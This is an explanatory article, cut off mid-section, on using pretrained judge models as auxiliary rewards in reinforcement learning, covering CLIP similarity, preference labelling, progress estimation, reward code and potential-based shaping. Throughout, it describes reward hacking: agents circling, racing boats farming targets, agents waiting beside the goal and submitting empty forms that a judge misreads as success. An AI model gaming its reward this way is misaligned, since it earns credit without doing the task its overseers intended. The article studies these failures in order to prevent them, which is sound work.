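# Adding foundation-model rewards to reinforcement learning: how they help agents and how they mislead them

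## Sparse rewards and the idea of adding a second one

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a reward, a number that grades what it did, and an algorithm adjusts the program so that its rewards rise. In many tasks the only reward available is a 1 for finishing and a 0 for everything else, and training on that alone is often slow or fails. One remedy is to add a second reward that arrives during the attempt. Engineers used to write this second reward by hand. More recently, researchers have taken it from foundation models, which are large models pretrained on broad data and reused for many tasks. Such a model can use images, video or text to score how well an attempt is going.

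The *agent* is the program being trained, and the *environment* is whatever it acts on, such as a video game or a simulated robot arm. At each step, the environment is in some *state* (in a game, the position of everything on the screen), and the agent picks an *action*, such as moving left. The agent's rule for picking actions is its *policy*, and learning means changing the policy. Each action leads to a new state and a reward. One run from start to finish is an *episode*. The reward that defines the task is the *environment reward*.

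An agent should not simply grab the largest reward on offer at the next step, since a good move may pay only later. The quantity it tries to maximise is the *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come in the episode, with later ones multiplied down:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, gives an example with γ = 0.99: a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17, so the shorter route is worth more. At γ = 0, only the reward for the next step counts. Practitioners nearly always set γ to 1 when training language models, where an action is the choice of the next word fragment and every text ends, according to Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on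 LLMs*, a survey of that area.

### Why a sparse reward stalls learning

An environment reward is *sparse* when it is zero almost everywhere. The trouble this causes is visible in the arithmetic of the learning rule. In the simplest algorithm that adjusts a policy directly, called REINFORCE, the agent plays some episodes with its current policy, and the algorithm then changes the policy's parameters by the average of

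∇ ln π(a|s) · G

over the actions taken. The first factor is the direction of change that would make action a more likely in state s. The second is the return that followed the action. Actions that led to a high return become more likely. If no episode reached the goal, every G is 0, every product is 0, and the policy stays where it was. An attempt that came within one step of the goal and an attempt that ran straight into a wall contribute exactly the same amount, which is nothing.

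Algorithms that estimate the value of each state have the same difficulty. They compute a state's value from the reward received there plus the discounted value of the next state, so information about the goal spreads backwards one step at a time. Until the agent first reaches the goal, every reward it receives is zero, and there is no information about the goal to spread.

The first success therefore has to come by chance, which becomes much less likely as tasks get longer. If a task needs 20 correct moves in a row and an untrained agent picks each move at random from four options, about one attempt in a trillion succeeds. Most real tasks are easier because many routes lead to the goal, but Yang and colleagues describe the same exponential decline for language models that must get a long chain of reasoning right before receiving any reward.

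The standard example of sparse rewards is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player must cross a room of ladders, ropes and a moving skull to fetch a key. The player scores no points before reaching the key, and falling or touching the skull is fatal. In *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an agent trained with A3C, then a common algorithm, played for 72 hours and more than 200 million frames. It still scored 0 and had settled on actions that tended to kill it almost at once. The agent got further when the researchers rewarded it for reaching spots in the room that they had marked by hand.

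Without hand-marked spots, an algorithm can still go beyond random play by adding a novelty bonus, a reward for reaching unfamiliar states, which pushes the agent to explore areas it would otherwise miss. Unlike the hand-marked spots, which reflect knowledge of the task, the bonus needs none, so it cannot favour the route to the key over any other unexplored area.

### Adding a reward and replacing one

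All the methods that add a reward share one formula:

R' = R + λF

The agent trains on the *shaped reward* R' = R + λF, where R is the environment reward, F is an *auxiliary reward* meant to guide learning, and λ is a weight that sets how much a unit of F counts relative to a unit of R. Whoever runs the training chooses λ. This practice is called reward shaping, and much of its appeal is that nothing else in the learning algorithm needs to change. Researchers still measure success by R alone, so an agent that earns a high R' without finishing any tasks has failed.

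Here F comes from a pretrained model, the *judge model*, and is added to an environment reward R that is trustworthy but sparse. A judge model's score can also be the whole reward, with no R. Yang and colleagues describe this use in language-model training, where one model rates another's answers. It suits tasks whose results no program can check, such as writing a good essay.

Studies that replace the environment reward R with a judge's scores are relevant to adding the two only where they show how judges err. An experiment without R can show that an agent learns something from the scores, but not that they improve on an environment reward, because there was none to compare them with. The judge's mistakes do carry over, since a model that scores a near miss as a success will do so whether its score is used alone or added to R.

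Early in training, the two uses differ less than the formula suggests. Until the agent first reaches the goal, R is 0 at every step and R' is λF, so the agent learns only from the judge's rewards. A small λ does not protect against the judge's errors in this phase, because multiplying every reward by the same number does not change which behaviour earns the most. The environment reward starts to correct these errors only after the first success, and a judge that leads the agent away from the goal can prevent that success.

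### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) gave an early example of how a hand-written auxiliary reward can mislead an agent. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, they trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a distant goal. The agent had to learn to balance and steer at the same time, and it would rarely reach the goal if it kept falling over, so they added a reward for progress. In their first experiments, the agent earned a reward for driving towards the goal but received no penalty for driving away from it, and it learned to ride in circles near its starting point.

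Under that reward, circling was a sensible thing to learn. The bicycle earned points for the half of each lap that brought it closer to the goal and lost none for the half that took it further away, so every lap added to its total. Suppose the reward was one point per metre gained and the goal was 1,000 metres away. A straight ride collects 1,000 points for progress and then ends. A circle 40 metres across collects 40 points a lap, so after 25 laps the circling agent has matched the straight ride (ignoring discounting and any reward for arrival), and it can keep going. Murphy gives a similar example from football, in which a player rewarded for touching the ball learns to touch it repeatedly instead of playing the match.

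If the agent had been penalized for losing ground at the same rate as it was rewarded for gaining it, every lap would have earned a total reward of zero. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general rule, called potential-based shaping, and traced well-known failures of shaping to rewards that break the rule.

The circling bicycle is a case of *reward hacking*, which is behaviour that scores highly on the training reward but fails the intended task. DeepMind (2020) uses the term specification gaming for much the same thing and had collected around 60 examples by then. An agent that merely performs badly does not qualify, because in reward hacking the fault is in the reward, not in how well the agent learned from it.

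A task's original reward can also cause such failures. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players score by hitting targets along the course, and the game does not directly reward progress around it. OpenAI's *faulty reward functions* describes an agent that found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them as they reappeared. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of winning, but the agent could keep scoring without finishing the race.

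Yang and colleagues argue, however, that each shaping component gives the agent another way to hack the reward, and that sparse rewards are harder to hack because they offer little to exploit. The designer therefore faces a tradeoff, because the signal that gets learning started is also the one the agent is most likely to exploit.

In the bicycle case, every individual reward was accurate, because the agent really was approaching the goal whenever it was rewarded for doing so. The failure came entirely from how the rewards added up. A judge model's rewards can fail in this way too, but the model can also misread what happened and reward a failure, which is called a false positive reward.

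### From hand-written terms to pretrained judges

Writing reward terms by hand requires someone who knows the environment well. To reward an agent for reaching spots in Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers had to choose the spots and write software to recognise objects on the screen. In *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019) replaced some of that work with plain instructions, such as "Jump over the skull while going to the left", and trained a network to predict whether an agent's behaviour matched them. In *Temporal Video-Language Alignment Network for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Ramachandra and Yu (2023) extended the method to match instructions with stretches of play. Their agents completed 15 tasks from the same game more often on average than agents trained with the earlier network. Murphy describes a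 foundation model called MineCLIP, which was pretrained on a large collection of videos with accompanying text. It scores the last few frames of play in Minecraft against a written goal, such as shearing a sheep for wool. A user can type a new goal for MineCLIP, whereas Goyal and colleagues would have needed a network trained on the game in question.

Their experiment has the full structure of later work but is small enough to show each part clearly. Crowd workers wrote instructions for 2,708 three-second clips of people playing the game, and the researchers kept 6,870 descriptions after discarding careless ones. They trained their network, called LEARN, on matched and mismatched pairs of behaviour and text. They then set 15 tasks, each with an environment reward of 1 for reaching a fixed spot and 0 otherwise. To this reward they added LEARN's output in potential-based form, multiplied by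 a weight λ. For each task, they tuned λ on the other 14.

After 500,000 steps, agents with the language reward had completed 1,529 episodes on average, against 903 for agents with the environment reward alone. The paper reports this as a 60% improvement, but the two averages give about 69%. Agents with the language reward learned significantly faster on 11 tasks and significantly slower on one, with no clear difference on the other three.

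LEARN achieved this with very little information. Its only data on the agent's behaviour was how often the agent had used each action. It received no images of the game, so an agent that jumped over the skull could earn the same score as one that jumped on the spot at the other end of the room. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the method worked anyway because most objects in the game allow only one kind of interaction, so the right mix of actions usually means the right events. A method that relies on this regularity may fail elsewhere. Pretrained image and video models receive far more information, but they were trained on other material, and a half-trained agent can easily produce scenes unlike anything in it.

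Whether a second reward helps therefore depends on four separate questions. The first is whether the judge's scores are accurate, rising as the agent gets closer to finishing and staying low when it fails. The second is whether the signal is added in a safe form. The bicycle's reward would have passed the first test but failed this one. The third is how heavily the signal is weighted, since small rewards at every step of a long episode can add up to more than the single reward for finishing. The fourth is whether an agent trained with the judge's help still does well on tasks and in settings it did not meet in training, which a faster learning curve on the training tasks does not establish.

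## How a pretrained model produces a reward signal

Some foundation models measure how well a picture matches a caption, and others answer questions in text. Developers rarely build either kind to produce rewards, so someone has to convert the model's output into a number for each step of an attempt before it can guide an agent. Much of what can go wrong depends on how they do this.

Researchers have used five main methods to get a reward from a pretrained model. They use the model to measure how closely an image of the current state matches a description of the goal, prompt it for a score, have it choose the better of two images, have it estimate how far a video has progressed, or have it write a program that calculates the reward. Most of the experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that are now several generations old, so their success rates are out of date, though the methods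 are still in use. Nearly all of them trained agents on the model-based reward alone, with no environment reward to improve on.

### Matching an image to a sentence

CLIP, a vision-language model from 2021, has two networks, one for images and one for text. Each converts its input into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow. Training on captioned images moved the arrows of matching pairs closer together and those of mismatched pairs apart. The angle between an image's arrow and a sentence's arrow therefore measures how well the two match.

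Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used this angle to train a simulated humanoid robot. They rendered an image of each state, computed its embedding x, and compared it with the embedding g of a goal sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". The reward was the cosine of the angle between them:

R(s) = (x · g) / (‖x‖ ‖g‖)

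The cosine is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. CLIP needed no further training for this. Specifying a new task required only a new sentence.

An image's embedding also reflects the background, the lighting and the robot's colour, none of which has anything to do with kneeling. To reduce their influence, Rocamonde and colleagues wrote a second sentence, the baseline, which describes the scene without the goal ("a humanoid robot"). They scaled all embeddings to length 1 and drew a line through the tips of the baseline's arrow and the goal's arrow. Movement along this line should correspond to whatever distinguishes a kneeling robot from a robot in general. The corrected reward shifts the image's embedding towards the line before comparing it with the goal:

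R(s) = 1 − ½ ‖αx_L + (1 − α)x − g‖²

Here x_L is the point on the line closest to x, and α sets the strength of the correction. At α = 0 the formula gives the plain cosine, because the squared distance between the tips of two arrows of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine. At α = 1 the reward depends only on the position along the line. The line may leave out something that matters, so the researchers did not set α to 1. They found that most intermediate values worked better than either 0 or 1.

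Even without the correction, the robot learned five of eight poses with a success rate of 100%, including kneeling, the splits and the lotus position. It reached 64% for standing with hands on hips and 0% for crossed arms and for standing on one leg. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP could not distinguish crossed arms from ordinary standing, and that the simulated robot may be unable to balance on one leg because its feet are round. One of the researchers judged the attempts and counted one as a success if the robot held the pose at least half the time.

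The success rate for kneeling rose from 36% with the simulation's standard graphics to 91% with more realistic textures, and then to 100% with a better camera angle. Distribution shift explains the difference, since CLIP learned from captioned pictures, few of which look like a bare physics simulation.

Model size mattered even more. The researchers tried four CLIP models as the source of reward on the kneeling task. Training with the largest model gave a success rate of 100%, compared with 0% for the other three. Reward quality, measured against human labels, improved smoothly with model size, so a modest gain in the reward's accuracy can determine whether an agent learns a task at all.

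Similarity rewards did much worse on tasks that involve handling objects. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun et al., 2024) tested CLIP rewards on seven tasks, and agents trained with them solved only the easiest, balancing a pole on a moving cart. The tasks they failed included opening a drawer, folding a cloth and straightening a rope. Progress in such tasks involves small changes in position, which captions rarely mention, so the embedding probably changes very little as the drawer slides open.

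### Asking for a score

Later vision-language models accept images and text together and reply in text. The obvious way to get a reward from one is to show it an image, state the goal and ask for a number. Wang and colleagues also tried this, asking for a score between 0 and 1 and training a network to predict the answers. In the drawer task, the network's reward stayed at 0 even along a run that opened the drawer, so it gave the agent no more guidance than a sparse reward. The researchers think the vision-language model had scored most of the training images 0, so the network made the smallest error by always predicting 0.

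Even when the scores vary, they may not be comparable, because each query is separate and nothing makes the model apply the same scale to the next image. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) tested this by having Gemini 1.5 Pro, then one of Google's leading models, rate frames from videos of robots completing tasks, one frame at a time. Later frames should score higher, since the robot is getting closer to finishing. The rank correlation between the scores and the true order of the frames was −0.08, where 1 is a perfect match and random numbers would give about 0.

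Asking the model a yes-or-no question about success avoids the problem of scale, but the resulting signal is as sparse as the environment reward and less reliable. Ma and colleagues also showed a model whole videos of simulated two-armed robots and asked whether each attempt had succeeded. About two-thirds of the attempts it marked as successes were failures, and each would have produced a false positive reward in reinforcement learning.

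### Choosing the better of two images

People often find it easier to say which of two essays is better than to give each a mark out of 100. RL-VLM-F, the method that Wang and colleagues proposed, relies on the same idea. It needs a one-sentence description of the goal and the images that the agent produces as it practises, and it repeats the following cycle:

1. The agent acts in the environment, and the program stores an image of each state.
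2. At intervals, the program draws random pairs of stored images and sends them to a vision-language model. A first prompt asks the model to describe each image and compare how well they achieve the goal. A second prompt includes that analysis and asks for a label: first image, second image or no discernible difference.
3. The program discards pairs without a preference and fits a separate neural network, the reward network, to the remaining labels. This network takes one image and outputs one score.
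4. The agent trains on the network's scores, produces new images, and the cycle starts again.

The fitting step uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two images, the formula gives the probability that the judge prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Suppose the network gives image A a score of 1.0 and image B a score of 0.2. Since e^1.0 is 2.72 and e^0.2 is 1.22, the predicted probability that the judge chooses A is 2.72 / (2.72 + 1.22) = 0.69. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the judge's actual choice. If the judge chose A, the penalty is 0.37. If the judge chose B, the penalty is 1.17 and the scores are corrected by a larger amount. Training adjusts the network to minimize the total penalty over all pairs.

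The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Scores of 101.0 and 100.2 also give a probability of 0.69, so the comparisons don't determine the zero point. This is harmless if all episodes have the same length, because shifting the scores then changes every episode's total by the same amount. If episodes can end early, adding 0.5 to every score rewards the agent for prolonging the episode, and subtracting 0.5 rewards it for ending quickly, although both versions fit the judge's labels equally well. The size of the gaps reflects how consistently the judge preferred one image to another, not how much the difference is worth in units of environment reward. Adding these scores to an environment reward therefore still requires choosing a zero point and the weight λ.

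Wang and colleagues found that RL-VLM-F outperformed CLIP similarity and direct scoring on all seven tasks. They also ran the method with perfect labels, calculated from each benchmark's own reward function, and RL-VLM-F matched or beat this version on six tasks. It beat the perfect labels on a task where a robot arm sweeps a cube into a hole. The researchers suspect that the benchmark's reward function was at fault, because it also rewards the robot for grasping the cube, even though it can push the cube in without grasping it.

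The labels were least accurate for pairs of images that showed similar progress, and accuracy generally rose as the difference grew. This makes the method better at telling a half-open drawer from a closed one than at guiding an agent through the last centimetre of a movement. Along a run that solved the task, the learned reward was noisy and dipped in many places where it should have risen. An agent can get stuck at such a dip because moving forward temporarily lowers its reward. In the cube task, the reward did not peak at the point of greatest progress.

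The researchers also made the arm transparent in the three robot-arm tasks so that the object was clearly visible to the judge. This is easy in a simulator but requires image editing in the real world. They switched from Gemini Pro to GPT-4V for cloth folding because Gemini Pro did poorly on it.

Researchers have since changed what the judge compares. A single image cannot show whether a ball is rolling towards the goal or away from it, so *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) uses the first, middle and last frames of two short stretches of behaviour. It trains the policy without a reward model, so there is no separate score to add to an environment reward. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) has the model rank a list of candidates. A ranking of four images gives six pairwise comparisons, whereas RL-VLM-F makes two calls to the model for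 each comparison. In Motif, the judge is a language model that compares text. Motif fits a reward to the model's preferences and adds it to the game score in NetHack, a dungeon game.

### Estimating progress

A video of the whole attempt gives the model judging it more information than one or two images would. In Ma and colleagues' Generative Value Learning (GVL), a vision-language model receives a video and a task description and estimates the percentage of the task completed at each frame. The target is 0 at the start and 100 when the goal is reached. For expert videos, Ma and colleagues measure progress as the share of the video that has elapsed, so a frame halfway through should score 50.

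In the simplest version of this method, the model receives the frames in their natural order. It then tends to return steadily rising numbers whatever the video shows, so failed attempts score much like successful ones. Ma and colleagues suggest that the model uses the order itself as a cue because it learned from videos that run forwards.

GVL solves this by shuffling the frames. It takes 30 frames from the video, shows the model the opening frame as a reference point, and presents the rest in random order. The model gives a percentage for each frame in turn, with its earlier answers in its context, which helps keep the percentages on one scale. The program then puts them back in the original order. The opening frame has to stay in place because many videos look equally plausible in reverse. Without it, the model could not determine whether a robot was opening a drawer or closing it.

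GVL reached a rank correlation of 0.74 on the same robot videos where single-frame scoring scored −0.08. On 250 harder tasks for a two-armed robot, such as folding a dress or removing gears from a board, its median correlation was only 0.12. Adding one example video with the correct percentages raised this to 0.37.

GVL's errors often came from the camera view. The model can't estimate progress if the robot's arm hides the object or the image is too coarse to show the change. Ma and colleagues used the estimates to give more weight to useful actions when training physical robots to imitate recorded demonstrations. Success improved on four of seven tasks and stayed the same on one. It fell from 6 to 4 out of 10 for opening a drawer and from 7 to 4.67 out of 10 for removing gears, two tasks in which the overhead camera did not show progress clearly. Progress is also hard to define for repetitive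 tasks such as stirring or wiping, where frames from the beginning and the end can look alike.

Shuffling requires a complete video, so GVL can only score an attempt after it ends. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built a judge that scores the current image, so it can give rewards during the attempt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model with 8 billion parameters, on frames from 24 collections of robot, human and simulated activity. Each frame's label was its position in the video, rounded to the nearest tenth, so nobody had to label frames by hand.

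Labels of this kind are easy to produce but imprecise. If a demonstrator pauses for two seconds, the label rises although nothing has changed. The videos mostly show tasks going well, so the judge is trained on few attempts that go backwards. After training, its average error was 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, down from 0.38 for the original Qwen3-VL. This is still large, since always answering 0.5 would give an average error of 0.27 if the test frames were spread evenly over the scale, as the training frames were.

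The judge was better at ordering states, which is more useful to an agent that has to learn which behaviour is better. It ordered 80% of pairs correctly on attempts by a simulated robot. Wu and colleagues also trained two other versions of the model, one to detect whether the task is complete and one to pick which of two frames is closer to the goal. They then used each judge to improve a robot policy that had learned from demonstrations and already succeeded in 55.6% of simulated attempts.

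| Question put to the judge | Success with the original Qwen3-VL | Success with the specially trained judge |
|---|---|---|
| How far along is the task? | 54.4% | 58.9% |
| Is the task complete? | 57.6% | 57.0% |
| Which of two frames is closer to the goal? | 53.3% | 56.6% |

Training on the simulator's own reward reached 60.7%, so the progress judge came fairly close. Adding all three trained judges together gave 55.3%, worse than any of them alone. However, each figure comes from a single training run, and repeated evaluations of the same policy varied by one to three percentage points, so many of these differences could be due to chance. Under the same conditions, training with three other robot judges from 2026 reached 53.4% (RoboReward), 57.4% (Robometer) and 51.1% (TOPReward), so RoboReward and TOPReward left the policy slightly worse than before.

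The table suggests that Qwen3-VL, a newer model, can judge whether a task is complete about as well without special training as with it, but that its progress scores still benefit from that training. Training made a bigger difference on physical robots, where Wu and colleagues used progress scores to select which recorded attempts a policy should imitate. The trained model raised the success rate on all four tasks. The original Qwen3-VL raised it on two tasks and lowered it on the other two, including a drop from 46.7% to 18.3% at opening a drawer.

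### Writing the reward as code

A language model can also write the reward function and then play no further part. It takes a description of the task and of the variables available in the simulator, and returns a short program. For opening a drawer, the program might subtract the distance between the gripper and the handle and add five times the distance the drawer has moved. The program needs very little computation to run at every step, and a person can read it.

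*Text2Reward* (2023) uses this method to produce rewards that guide the agent through intermediate steps. The reward program uses variables such as positions rather than images. This is an advantage in a simulator, where every object's position is available, but a serious obstacle outside one. *DrS* (2024), which presents a competing method, points out that Text2Reward also assumes access to the task's source code and to examples of instructions paired with finished reward programs.

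A program written in one go may crash, or it may run and still be a poor guide. *Eureka* (2023) deals with this by trial and error:

1. The language model reads the task description and the environment's code and writes several candidate reward functions.
2. The system trains an agent with each candidate and measures the result with a fitness function, a separate measure of how well the agent does the actual task.
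3. The system adds the best candidate and a summary of its results to the prompt, and the language model writes a new set.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, the system returns the best reward function it has found.

An environment reward can serve as the fitness function and so help select the auxiliary reward, even if the agent never trains on the sum of the two. The drawback is the number of training runs, since five rounds of 16 candidates require 80.

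A reward program typically fails by accurately measuring the wrong thing, rather than by misperceiving the scene, as CLIP apparently did when it mistook crossed arms for a normal stance. The drawer program above rewards the agent for keeping its gripper near the handle. Much like the circling bicycle, an agent could earn that reward without ever pulling. Some goals are also hard to express in variables. Wang and colleagues give the example of folding cloth, which would require a program to track many points on the fabric, and the relevant points can change from one fold to the next.

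### How the methods compare

Most studies test one method against a few weaker alternatives. *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2024) compares four methods across the same set of environments: similarity, direct scoring, preferences and code. It does not include progress estimation from video.

Their environments included five web tasks, such as ticking the right checkboxes or using an autocomplete field, and three robot-arm tasks that Wang and colleagues had also used. The other two environments were Wordle, in which the player has six guesses to find a hidden word, and NetHack, which has long episodes and dungeons that change with every game. The judge was Llama 3 for text and PaliGemma, a small open vision-language model, for images. The agents received no environment reward, and the researchers averaged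 the results over ten runs.

Preferences were the only method that worked in every environment. Direct scoring did almost as well on the web tasks, which are short and vary little, but fell far behind in NetHack. Similarity did worst overall. Agents trained on preference-based rewards scored 89.9 on average, about the same as the 86.3 for agents trained on human-designed rewards, although the judge for the robot tasks had additional training in this comparison.

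Similarity ranked low, but it might have done better with a larger encoder. For text environments, Klissarov and colleagues computed it with a small sentence encoder, while the other methods could use Llama 3. Rocamonde and colleagues had found that an agent learned to kneel only with rewards from the largest CLIP model.

The results for code depended mostly on what information the language model received. On the robot tasks, GPT-4o's programs based on camera images led to a 79% success rate when the prompt included an expert demonstration and 0% when it did not. With direct readings of the robot's state instead of images, its programs led to 76% when it also received background knowledge about the environment and 5% when it did not. Llama 3 reached only 10% even with that knowledge. Preferences from PaliGemma led to 72% with images alone. Language models have become much better at programming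 since 2024, so the gap between strong and weak models has probably narrowed, but no model can use measurements that the environment does not provide.

Preferences were unreliable when the model giving them lacked accurate information about the environment. In the cube-sweeping task, rewards from PaliGemma led to a success rate of only 15%. Success rose substantially after the researchers trained PaliGemma on about 100 images from the task, captioned by GPT-4o. They also tested a version of Wordle with altered colour codes. Llama 3's preferences still followed the usual rules and had little to do with good play until the researchers explained the change in the prompt. A model's general knowledge can mislead it when an environment looks familiar but follows different rules.

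### The cost of querying a large model

Reinforcement learning often takes hundreds of thousands of steps or more, and a large model is slow compared with a simulator. On one graphics processor, Wu and colleagues' judges took 0.36 seconds to give a progress score and 7.1 seconds to compare two frames. Comparisons took longer because the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. Their training runs lasted about 768,000 steps. With one query per step, run in sequence, progress scores would take 77 hours and comparisons would take 63 days. Running queries in parallel shortens the wait but does not reduce the total computation.

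Querying the judge less often saves computation. Wu and colleagues queried it every ten steps and repeated its last answer in between, which cuts the number of queries to a tenth. Querying every five steps brought no consistent benefit, perhaps because a robot's surroundings barely change in that time. With 16 steps between queries, the agent was receiving rewards based on outdated situations, and its success rate with the comparison judge fell from 56.6% to 52.6%.

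Scoring images by similarity takes less computation than generating written answers, because CLIP is small by current standards and only has to produce an embedding. It can also process stored images in batches. Even so, Rocamonde and colleagues spread the rendering and CLIP computations over four GPUs, while the learning algorithm needed only one.

*Distillation*, which means training a small network to reproduce the large model's judgements, saves even more computation. The reward network in RL-VLM-F is an example. Suppose the large model labels 10,000 pairs of images with two calls per pair, and the agent then trains for a million steps. This takes 20,000 calls to the large model, compared with a million if it scored every step directly. Each time RL-VLM-F updates the small network, it also uses it to recalculate the rewards for all the steps in the agent's memory, which would take far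 too much computation with the large model.

Distillation changes the errors in the reward as well as the compute needed to produce it. The small network tends to average out contradictory answers the large model gives about similar images, but it learns any mistake the large model makes every time. It also lacks the large model's broad pretraining, so its scores may be unreliable for images unlike those it was trained on. An agent keeps producing such images as it improves, so RL-VLM-F collects labels throughout training.

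Labelling everything in advance is safer if the agent also learns from a fixed set of recordings. *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (2024) has the judge compare pairs of images from an existing dataset, fits the reward network to those labels, and trains the policy on the same data, so the agent gathers no new experience that could fall outside that data. In one NetHack experiment where agents did gather new experience, Klissarov and colleagues asked the judge to favour behaviour that explored the dungeon and avoided repetition. Agents did well when the researchers gathered new preferences during training, but their performance collapsed when all the preferences came from data collected beforehand.

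## Adding the signal without changing which behaviour is best

Ng and colleagues introduced potential-based shaping in 1999. Under this rule, an agent cannot gain by going in circles as the bicycle did, even if the judge model's scores are bad. The rule takes only one multiplication and one subtraction per step. But its conditions are easy to overlook, and some recent methods that use judge models do not meet them.

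### The theorem and its proof

Suppose that every state s has a score Φ(s) for how promising it is, such as a judge's estimate of how far a robot has got with opening a drawer. This score is the *potential function*. In potential-based shaping, an agent that moves from state s to state s' receives the auxiliary reward

F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Roughly, the agent receives a reward when the potential rises and a penalty when it falls. Ng and colleagues proved that a policy is optimal for the shaped reward R + F exactly when it is optimal for R alone. This property, *policy invariance*, holds even if the scores are noisy, biased or backwards.

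The proof consists of adding up the auxiliary rewards over an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T. With discounting, the sum begins

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second takes it away again. The same happens to the potential of every state along the way, so the sum collapses like a telescope, and all that remains is

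γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The starting potential Φ(s₀) is the same whatever the agent does, so it cannot favour one policy over another. The term γ^T Φ(s_T) approaches zero if the episode never ends, provided that γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. It is also zero if the episode ends in a state with zero potential. In either case, every policy's return falls by exactly Φ(s₀), so the ranking of policies does not change. This holds even if the environment is partly random, because the cancellation happens within each episode.

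Because shaping preserves the whole ranking of policies, a policy that is nearly optimal for the shaped reward is also nearly optimal for the task. This matters because training rarely finds the exact optimum. The weight λ does not change the ranking either, since λΦ is also a potential function, but it does affect how quickly the agent learns.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that if an auxiliary reward does not have this form, adding it makes a worse policy optimal in some tasks. Another form may still be safe for a particular task, but anyone who uses one needs a separate argument for why.

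### An agent that waits beside the goal

A small example shows what the potential-based form changes. An agent is one step from the goal. Reaching the goal earns an environment reward of 1 and ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9. A judge model gives the agent's current state a score of 0.2, which correctly reflects that the agent is close to the goal.

If the agent receives this score at every step it spends there, waiting forever earns 0.2 + 0.18 + 0.162 + … = 2.0, while finishing earns 1. The agent therefore does best by never finishing, even though the judge's score is correct.

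In potential-based form, with Φ = 0.2, each step of waiting earns 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.02, and waiting for ever earns −0.2. Finishing earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, because the potential drops to zero when the episode ends. The gap between finishing and waiting is 1, the same as under the environment reward alone.

| What the agent does | Environment reward alone | Score of 0.2 added at every step | Score added in potential-based form |
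|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes at once | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Waits ten steps, then finishes | 0.35 | 1.65 | 0.15 |
| Waits for ever | 0.00 | 2.00 | −0.20 |

Every entry in the last column is 0.2 below the corresponding entry for the environment reward, as the theorem requires. When the agent receives the score directly, the order reverses, and every extra step of waiting raises the return.

### Why the last state needs a potential of zero

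The leftover term γ^T Φ(s_T) can change which behaviour is best if an episode can end in more than one state. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two endings, the first with an environment reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second with an environment reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. If the agent starts from a state with potential 0 and γ is 0.9, stepping into the first ending earns 100 + 9 = 109 and stepping into the second earns 900. The agent learns to choose the second, which gives no environment reward, even though the auxiliary reward has the form γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

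Judge models make this situation likely, since they can mistake one ending for another. Suppose that an agent has to fill in a web form, and that pressing the submit button ends the episode whether or not the entries are right. The environment reward is 1 for a correct form and 0 otherwise. The judge sees only the confirmation page, which always looks the same, so it gives both endings a potential of 1. The agent can submit the empty form in one step or complete it properly in nine. With γ = 0.9, and before subtracting the same Φ(s₀) from both totals, the returns are:

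- Submitting at once: 0.9 × 1 = 0.90
- Completing the form: 0.9⁸ × 1 + 0.9⁹ × 1 = 0.43 + 0.39 = 0.82

The false ending gives the higher return. Completing an eight-step form would still be slightly better, with a return of 0.91, but from nine steps onwards the agent does better by submitting an empty form. With a potential of zero at both endings, the return is 0 for submitting an empty form and 0.43 for completing it, and the judge's mistake no longer affects which policy is best.

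Grześ therefore requires the potential to be zero in whichever state an episode ends. He had earlier suggested setting the last auxiliary reward to zero instead, but that doesn't solve the problem, because the sum of auxiliary rewards then ends with the potential of the second-to-last state, which also depends on the agent's choices.

The rule applies to time limits too. If the program stops every episode after 500 steps, the 500th state counts as an ending, whatever it is. The same state can keep its ordinary potential in episodes that continue past it. Some learning algorithms are an exception because they treat a time limit as an interruption and add an estimate of the reward the agent would have gone on to earn. An accurate estimate already includes −Φ(s_T), which cancels the leftover term.

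Giving the goal a potential of zero, even though it is the most promising state, makes the last step cancel whatever the agent gained from rising potentials on the way. Those gains guide the agent during the episode but don't add to its total reward.

### Scores that change and scores that depend on the past

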